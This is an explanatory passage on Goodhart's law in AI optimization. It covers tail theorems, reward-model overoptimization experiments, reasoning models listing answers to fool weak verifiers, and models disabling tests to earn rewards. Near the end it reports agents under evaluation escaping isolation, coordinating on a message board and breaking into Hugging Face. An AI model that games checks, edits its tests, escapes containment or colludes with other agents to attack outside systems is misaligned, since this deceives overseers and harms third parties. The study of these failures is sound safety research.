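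In their light-tailed case, the goal and error are normally distributed, and the goal varies more. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25. Options that score 10 then have an average goal value of 8 if the error is independent of the goal, 7.1 if their covariance is +0.25, and 10 if it is −0.25. The covariance changes the rate of improvement, but the average goal value rises with the score in each case. Normal distributions are unusual in that this average is a straight-line function of the score over the whole range, so a proxy that failed at the top would already look bad in the middle.

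In the heavy-tailed case, the goal value has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and low goal values produce large errors. Among options scoring above 100, the average goal value is about 0.0001 with a tail parameter of 3 and about 0.000001 with a parameter of 4, which means a lighter tail. The lighter tail makes the outcome worse here because an enormous error is then even stronger evidence of a very low goal value.

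Light tails are not enough for safety either, as a counterexample from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, shows. The goal has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An excellent option can score 10 only if its goal is ten standard deviations above average, while a mediocre one needs an error of only about 4.5 standard deviations. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre options, and the average goal never gets past 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, since options near the top of the mediocre range need the least luck.)

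### Why a KL penalty does not help with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in the KL penalty, a standard safeguard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, developers train a reward model on human judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. They usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from its original version. They hope that a model that stays close to its old behaviour will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

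Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy upper tail, then for any target reward and any divergence limit above zero, however small, some policy (a rule for choosing actions or outputs) exceeds the target while staying within the limit. Such a policy very occasionally produces an extremely overrated output.

Suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³. A new policy produces outputs with rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 15, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.15 nats. If it instead produces outputs with rewards above a million in one case in 100,000, its average reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, raising the average reward by about 10 in this way requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold, because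 the log-probability of exceeding a given reward falls in proportion to that reward.

When the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality has light tails, such a small divergence can't change average quality much. The policy therefore earns an enormous reward but is no better than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although their theorem doesn't show that the policy becomes worse than the original model.

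The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty, which could allow real quality to rise too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then gain reward most easily by making its hacks more extreme.

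The rewards that one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, as did a second reward model's rewards for random strings of tokens. Starling's rewards for random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings that Starling overrated found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail further out.

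Gao and colleagues had seen true quality decline under optimization, but according to these results, that should not happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the two are probably dependent.

A designer can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward. That works when the extreme values are errors, but not always when they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its designer capped the reward, the reward would now omit the difference between large losses and ruinous ones, and the agent would stop distinguishing them.

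### Scarce resources

Limited resources are an obvious reason for errors and goals to be dependent. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose score includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute benefits the person but uses more of a shared resource, so the robot can raise the attributes in its score by lowering the others.

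The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100, but the score includes only revenue and engagement. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, then shifts resources evenly from them to revenue and engagement.

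| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early steps help because they improve things that were in short supply. The last step raises the score by 0.14 points and removes the last two points of diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the score includes. Their main theorem shows that completely optimizing any incomplete score takes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for any level of utility that counts as acceptable, the states that are both feasible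 and acceptable form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that an attribute missing from the score can fall low enough.

The theorem's conclusion depends on its conditions. In the table, no attribute can fall below zero, so true utility stops falling at 14.1. If two attributes trade one for one and their value to the person never changes, a robot can exchange them forever without any loss. Extreme exchanges become harmful when each added unit of one attribute is worth less than the last or requires giving up more of the other. The theorem also concerns the end of the process, and a robot that stopped at the second row of the table would have left its designers better off.

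Two changes to the model prevent the loss. The first is to have the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. A suitably chosen score then can't rise without utility rising too, but the robot must be able to avoid affecting things nobody has listed. The second is for the person to revise the score at regular intervals, so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often the score is revised. If the robot could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the person's only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

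### Where the path turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counted less. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. Any reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more of that reward the further its point lies in that direction.

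Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. While the policy is inside the solid, this also improves the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

A small example has two dimensions, x and y, neither of which can be negative, and a physical limit, x + y ≤ 3. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is y, so their gradients are about 63 degrees apart. Starting from (0, 0), the policy follows the proxy's gradient straight to (2, 1), where the proxy is 5 and the true reward is 1. There it meets the limit and slides along it to (3, 0), where the proxy is 6 and the true reward is back to 0. The limit forces a trade between x and y, and the policy gives up y because the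 proxy weights it too lightly.

This gives a rule for stopping early when the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. Training should stop when the proxy's improvement per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum rate, because beyond that point some true reward within the permitted angle would get worse. In the example, the rate drops to 32% of its maximum at the turn. With θ = 63 degrees, the threshold is 89%, so training stops at (2, 1). A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees would use a threshold of 26% and continue training to (3, 0).

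The protection from the stopping rule depends on how accurate the bound on the angle is, and setting that bound requires some knowledge of what the proxy leaves out. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from how developers learned the reward. If the estimate is too low, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule, and if it is too high, the designer stops training too early.

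Experiments tested the idea in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this work with quantilizers and with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as attempts to reduce risk by limiting optimization power.

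### From the theorems to real systems

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites both tail papers, and its subtitle refers to a "principled limit" on general-purpose AI optimization. Whether the theorems justify such a limit in practice depends on how common the strong case is. The best reason to expect it often is that goal and error are probably seldom independent. A score that omits a constraint tends to overrate the options that gain by breaking it, and scarce resources make such gains common.

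Feedback may also produce heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a deployed algorithm changes the environment in which people judge it. They simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the candidate that scored highest on that measure had a true satisfaction score of only 986, while the best candidate's was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about practice.

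There is some evidence against expecting the strong case, though it is also limited. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. About four in five cases in Karwowski and colleagues' simulations showed no fall, but the simulations used random rewards in small worlds, and nobody knows how these compare with the rewards developers write. Majka and El-Mhamdi demonstrate their strict version of the strong case with an example they built so that low goal values come with large errors. They leave open what happens when goal and error are both heavy-tailed and depend on each other. Most of these theorems describe a limit, whereas real training ends after a finite number of steps.

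The theorems therefore give a reason to demand evidence that a proxy is safe before optimizing it harder. A good correlation in ordinary use doesn't show that, and nobody can locate the turning point without knowing something about the tails, the dependence or the angle. But the theorems don't establish that the next increase in optimization will cause harm, or that any harm would be catastrophic.

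The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that the argument, taken generally, proves too much. If extreme optimization for slightly wrong values destroys nearly everything of value, it should make little difference whether those values belong to a machine or to another person. People's values differ, and might still differ after long reflection. A future optimized hard for a neighbour's values would then be almost worthless by one's own. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt the argument about machines too.

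Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example suggests part of the answer, because leaving attributes out of the score does more harm in it than weighting them differently. Suppose someone values all four attributes of the recommender but counts revenue double. Optimizing completely for that person's values gives the original designers a utility of 18.9 out of a possible 20, while optimizing for the score that omits two attributes gives them 14.1.

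This reassurance depends on how the neighbour values additional amounts of each attribute. Suppose the designers have 100 units of resources to divide among the four attributes, and they value each attribute by the square root of its amount. Their best division is 25 units each, for a total value of 20. A neighbour who simply adds up the amounts, counting revenue 1% more than the rest, would put all 100 units into revenue. The designers would then get a value of 10, half of what was possible, even though the neighbour's weights differ from theirs by only 1%.

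## What experiments show when search strength is increased

People use a proxy when they can't easily measure the true objective, so in ordinary use they rarely see where the two diverge. Experimenters therefore build tasks in which they can compute both. They have a system optimize only the proxy, then make its search stronger and record how the true objective changes.

### A reward model in place of people

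In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran one of the early experiments of this kind to find out how far developers can optimize a language model against a reward model before the answers get worse. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

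With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much the optimization helps at the start, and β how strongly it later works against the true objective. Both numbers were fitted to the data, separately for each method. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n, and at e times the peak distance (about 2.7 times) for reinforcement learning.

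As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. Losing all of it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws, so a developer who uses best-of-n is far more likely to pass the peak than to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

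Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, regardless of size. The formula for reinforcement learning also implies that replacing the proxy k times during training, each time with one trained on fresh judgements, would add βd log k to the final gold score. That prediction depends on simplifying assumptions, and the experiment did not test it.

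Two other changes made little difference. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model did not exploit the proxy more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

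"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because well-behaved independent noise would slow the score's rise but never reverse it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy rewards length even after extra length has stopped helping. The shape of the curves fits this explanation, but the experiment did not isolate length or any other feature as the cause.

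The gold model is also only a stand-in for what people want, and the experiment leaves out any difference between the two. The experiment measures a general loss of quality and doesn't show a system breaking a particular unstated constraint.

### Sudden drops in simulated tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and some covered only part of the road network.

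In one traffic task, the agent drives cars that are joining a motorway. The true objective is mainly a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. The cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the stopped cars made no progress. The road and the proxy were the same in both cases, but only the larger networks violated the unstated constraint that every car should get onto the motorway.

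In Pan and colleagues' experiments, five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as networks grew. In four of those cases, the fall was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour, which the researchers call a *phase transition*. Extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted it. Checking the overall correlation between proxy and true reward would not have predicted it either, since the correlation was positive in most of the cases that went wrong. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

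One of the five failures is debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true objective is to minimize expected cost, which might be a poorer patient's priority. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment.

Besides network size, the measures of strength were training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the accuracy of its observations. The researchers varied precision by rounding the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant. More COVID testing, which gave the agent a better picture of infections, had a similar but smaller effect. These two results fit the usual account of stronger optimization less well, because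 the agents' proxy scores did not rise noticeably as the true reward fell. The more precise agent ended up with a worse policy that scored about the same, so monitoring the proxy alone would not have revealed the decline.

The other four proxies caused no fall in true reward as networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned game points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane safely at the start. Whether a proxy does harm can also depend on how optimization is strengthened. Larger networks did no damage with a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, but longer training on a proxy with the same flaw first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

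### Rules, lists and reasoning effort

Unlike the previous two studies, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that reason at length before they answer. The models were given 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." Some models instead listed the answers, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound." Others disguised the list as a rule by writing that a train is eastbound if it contains this particular car or that one.

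A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right label will accept a list of names in place of a general rule. Helff and colleagues detected such lists by renaming all the trains and cars without changing their colours or other properties. A rule about red cars still works on the renamed puzzle, but a list of old names fails because those names no longer appear. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one. The instructions asked for a rule that captured the underlying pattern, but the score did not include that constraint.

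OpenAI's gpt-5-mini was run at three settings of reasoning effort. The table combines its shortcuts with the number of puzzles it really solved, which is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens per puzzle | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 1,200 | about 548 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | about 4,900 | about 678 | 32 | 4.5% |
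| High | about 13,100 | about 795 | 84 | 9.6% |

Raising gpt-5-mini's effort from low to high added mostly real solutions, about 247 compared with 84 shortcuts. But shortcuts grew faster in proportion, so they made up a larger share of the answers the weak verifier accepted. On the 250 hardest puzzles, that share was about 24% at medium effort and 35% at high effort. The test was modest, with one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, but the rise from 0 to 84 shortcuts is far too large to be due to chance.

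The models also took many more shortcuts on harder tasks. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in complexity levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. One small model, gpt-5-nano, accounts for 368 of them, but at high effort all but one of gpt-5-mini's shortcuts were also in levels 11 to 20. The calculation for searches that stop at the first success predicts this increase with difficulty.

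Science problems show a similar pattern, with shortcuts more common on harder problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often solutions replaced the essential derivation with guessing, numerical search or incomplete enumeration. A panel of language models found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The panel agreed with human experts about 75% of the time and missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

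Ren and colleagues also measured the effect of stating the missing constraint. When they told three strong models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to give up, the strictest wording cut reported accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, so the constraint was binding. Nearly five of the roughly eight points lost came from shortcuts, and the rest from honest solutions that the models no longer completed.

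The difficulty of a benchmark's tasks can also hide how improving a model affects reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding benchmark, found less reward hacking in the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that these models would still hack on harder tasks.

### Finding loopholes or having learned them

The result with gpt-5-mini has two possible explanations. When the model reasons for longer, it may consider more candidate answers, including ones that exploit the verifier. Or earlier training may have rewarded such answers, and longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to do what it already learned. That training was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an automatic check determines whether an answer earns a reward.

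Helff and colleagues emphasize that models without RLVR took no shortcuts. This is weaker evidence for the second explanation than it seems, because those models also wrote much less.

| Model | RLVR | Tokens per puzzle | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | presumably none | about 400 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | none | about 2,700 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | presumably none | about 2,700 | 0 |
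| OLMo-3 32B | yes | about 16,000 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes, for longer | about 14,600 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | presumably yes | about 9,400 | 4 |
| gpt-5-nano | presumably yes | about 6,200 | 368 |

The researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. No model without RLVR used more than about 3,500 tokens per puzzle, and gpt-5-mini took no shortcuts at 1,200 tokens. Short reasoning could therefore explain why the models without RLVR took no shortcuts just as well as different training could.

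The two OLMo models, whose training is public, make it easier to tell the explanations apart. OLMo-3 32B reasoned for even longer than gpt-5-mini did at high effort and failed most of the harder puzzles, but it never used a list. OLMo-3.1, which had the same setup and more RLVR, used one 13 times with slightly fewer tokens. Long reasoning is evidently not enough to produce the shortcut. RLVR does not always produce it either, because OLMo-3 also had RLVR.

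gpt-5-mini had the same training at every effort setting. At low effort it never fell back on a list, though it solved only 8% of the hardest puzzles and so had many opportunities to. Training alone therefore did not produce the shortcuts either. The most natural reading of both comparisons is that training made the shortcut available and longer reasoning made the model use it.

In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded using the weak verifier and the other using the strict verifier, which used renamed puzzles. The first copy's scores on the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the weak verifier kept rising while its score on the strict one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero throughout.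 The missing constraint made no visible difference during the first half of the first copy's training. Without the strict verifier for comparison, the developers would have seen only a rising reward in the second half as well.

In this run, the search that found the loophole happened during training, so the second explanation still depends on optimization strength, measured in training steps instead of tokens. A cleaner test would run both trained copies at several levels of reasoning effort. If more search were enough by itself, the copy trained on the strict verifier would also begin to list trains when it reasoned for longer. Helff and colleagues do not report such a test, and their evidence comes from one kind of puzzle.

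Other work suggests that models may not spend the extra tokens looking for loopholes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects hacking by cutting a model's reasoning short, on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than doing the task. Writing a list of trains, for example, takes little thought. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that coding models usually try to solve the task first and search the project's history for the answer only when they get stuck. Perhaps gpt-5-mini at low effort submits a wrong rule without noticing the error, while at high effort it checks the rule, finds that it fails and looks for something that will pass. Helff and colleagues could not see the model's reasoning, so this is a guess.

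### Longer training from different starting points

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces during training. A run of 100,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of containing any cheating to reward if the model cheats once in ten million attempts, but it would contain about a hundred cases if the model cheats once in a thousand. The same amount of optimization could therefore have very different results depending on how often the model cheats at the start.

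*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It earns a reward if the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is correct, so they can tell when a model has earned the reward by changing the target or disabling the test.

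In the first experiment, only two of eight ordinary open models learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although the loophole was open to them throughout. More training against a flawed score does not always lead models to exploit it, at least within a run of this length.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, but first trained the models to imitate examples from a stronger one, a common preparatory step. The examples were 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these, roughly 190, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. After this preparation, most of the models that had not cheated before learned to cheat during the same reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its answers by the end. Llama3.1-8B still did not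 cheat, and nobody has established why.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples first and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout. The model also solved about 78% of the problems correctly, more than under any other treatment they tried. They also tested three smaller models, keeping the total at 2,000 examples and varying the share that showed cheating. Cheating began sooner when that share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%.

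This is the clearest evidence that training history can matter more than search. The loophole and the amount of reinforcement learning were the same, and a small difference in the earlier examples led to the different results. A few demonstrations of cheating make a model much more likely to discover a loophole, but they are not necessary, since two models learned to cheat without any. One of those, Qwen2.5-3B, found its own method, changing the target to a number it could reach, whereas Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test, as o4-mini had done in some of the examples.

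Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied four open models that had learned about their testing environment before reinforcement learning. Over 500 training steps, the models' pass rates on a weak evaluator rose above those on a strict one. Agents with only the prior knowledge or only the reinforcement learning passed almost no hacking on to other agents. The number of steps an agent takes on a task can also matter. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between proxy and real scores widens as coding agents are allowed more steps.

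### More samples from a fixed model

Training and longer reasoning both change what a model does, so it is hard to isolate the effect of search with them. Best-of-n keeps the model fixed and varies only the number of samples. Recent studies of it report several outcomes besides the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

If the reward model can only pass or fail an answer, wrongly accepted answers, like the false passes that Stroebl and colleagues found in programming, limit accuracy no matter how many answers the search draws. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that wrongly rejected answers only make the search take longer.

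With graded scores, the result depends on which answers score highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models the search as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. It identifies four possible patterns as the number of draws increases, including steady improvement and reward hacking. Even with normally distributed scores, hacking appears when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely enough, for much the same reason that bad delivery plans with heavy-tailed errors displace good ones. The experiments matched this classification, but the theory describes very large numbers of draws, and it is not yet known how to recognize each pattern at practical numbers.

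*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible outcomes as the number of draws grows: true quality may rise steadily, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls the rise and fall "inevitable" for a broad class of methods, but its theorem allows the other three outcomes. Its procedure, HedgeTune, looks for the best number of draws using outputs with both proxy and true scores.

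Their theorem that true quality changes direction at most once, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, is too strong. Suppose most delivery plans are good and worth 1 point. Plans in the top tenth of the proxy's ranking are bad and worth 0, except that those in the top thousandth are good again, and those in the top millionth are bad. The average true value of the selected plan is about 0.90 with one draw, 0.05 with 50 draws, 0.97 with 30,000 and practically zero with ten million.

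So the value falls, recovers and falls again. The claim holds if true quality changes direction at most once as outputs rise in the proxy's ranking, but a developer would have to know that this is true of the highest-ranked outputs, which small searches almost never produce. In this example, a developer who stopped testing at 30,000 draws might conclude that the danger had passed.

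## Narrow tasks that strong agents solved by breaking unstated limits

Systems have broken people's limits even on tasks whose goal fits in one sentence. Most of these cases are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because nobody deliberately varied the strength of the search, but they make it easier to identify which limit a system crossed and why the limit failed. Sometimes the designer never stated the limit, or stated it without enforcing it, and sometimes the system recognized the limit and crossed it anyway. Only the cases where nobody stated the limit exactly fit the claim that stronger optimization makes unstated constraints matter. If a system already recognizes a limit, adding it to the instructions may change little.

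### A circuit that tells two tones apart

An early case used artificial evolution instead of an agent. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that a computer designed this way. The circuit received a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz and had to output 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used a chip with logic cells that software can rewire, and let the search configure a 10-by-10 corner of it. A string of 1,800 bits specified each design. The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played five bursts of each tone, and scored the design by how much its average output voltage differed between tones. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining and mutating the population, choosing higher-ranked strings more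 often as parents.

Even this simple score needed a correction. Without it, a circuit that merely connected its input to its output gained a few undeserved points. The search got stuck on such circuits, which shows that a flawed score can stall a weak search too.

Telling the tones apart is very easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods roughly 100,000 times longer, and many people thought the task was impossible. The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

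The evolved circuit broke two assumptions that digital engineers make, that a logic gate is a switch with two states and that cells affect each other only through the wires between them. Its gates did not work as logic, and Thompson writes that some of the waveforms it produced as it evolved would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". He then held cells at constant values to find which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and several of those had no connection through which they could influence the output. Holding one of these unconnected cells constant still badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that such cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

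The limit that gates be used as logic was unstated, but Thompson did not want it enforced either. He had dropped the usual design rules to find out what the silicon could do, so the result was a success for him. An engineer who needed the same design to run on many chips would have had a true unstated constraint, because the score measured performance on only one chip.

The circuit also departed from digital behaviour early. At generation 220 the best design could not yet do the task, but its output already contained oscillations faster than the chip can make logic transitions. So even a weak search produced designs that broke the usual rules, long before it produced a useful one.

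### A radio and a hallucination

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems. Because they looked for surprising cases, the collection can't show how common such behaviour is, but several accounts fit the claim closely.

In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They removed the capacitors, which normally set the circuit's rhythm, to force an unusual design. The score rewarded any measurable signal, closeness to 25 kHz, and steadiness over a two-millisecond sample. One circuit scored almost perfectly, yet an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver. It used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Those waves were steady enough over two milliseconds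 to earn a good score.

Bird and Layzell wanted the circuit to generate its own signal, but their score did not require it, so this case fits exactly. As in Thompson's case, the researchers had removed the part that the ordinary solution depends on. This makes ordinary successes rare and so, in the pass/fail calculation, raises the share of successes that break a rule.

A second example comes from the computer game NetHack, in which players explore a dungeon full of monsters. A team trained an agent to find one character, the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed to reach her. The new agent was credited with finding her in 40% of its games, usually without going near her. It stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. Monsters then looked different at every step, and eventually one next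 to the agent looked like the Oracle. The scoring code checked only for her image, so it recorded a success.

Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had missed the loophole. The team suspected that its agent found the loophole because it searched more deeply. They had rewarded exploration using a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. Dharna and colleagues note that this explanation is speculation. The new method differed from the old ones in more than strength, and nobody ran it at several strengths to check the explanation.

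In another case from the collection, better preparation made a loophole unattractive. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play Minecraft, first by having them imitate videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. A glitch let an agent make a crafted item appear in its inventory without using any materials, and the reward counted the item anyway. An agent that had imitated a broad range of videos learned to exploit the glitch. An agent with extra training on the opening minutes of human games didn't, probably because it was already good at ordinary crafting. Only real tools lead to further rewards later in the game, so an agent that can make them does worse by using the glitch.

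### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each narrow task gives the agent a program with a specified vulnerability and requires it to write a working exploit. The agent proves that the exploit works by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure everything the models could do.

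Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents got around their isolation and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

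OpenAI's technical report has the best evidence about difficulty. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The developers had unintentionally made at least some of them impossible, because the specified vulnerability could not be exploited, so an agent could pass those tasks only by cheating.

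These agents stood out for more than the difficulty of their tasks. An agent that can't solve its task keeps working, which gives it more time to explore its surroundings. The agents also influenced each other. Of the 533 that were active on the board during the main period of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The 700 participants therefore did not arrive at the loophole independently, and we can infer little from their number about how often a single agent would have attacked Hugging Face on its own.

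Reasoning effort also seems to have mattered. OpenAI gave the agents different budgets of reasoning tokens, some far beyond what its products allow, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe their environment and eventually join the board. It wrote only that participation "could rise" with the difficulty of the task and the number of reasoning tokens. This fits the claim that stronger optimization makes unstated constraints matter more. But the runs were meant to measure hacking ability, and a message from another agent could change what an agent did at any level of effort.

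### What the agents understood

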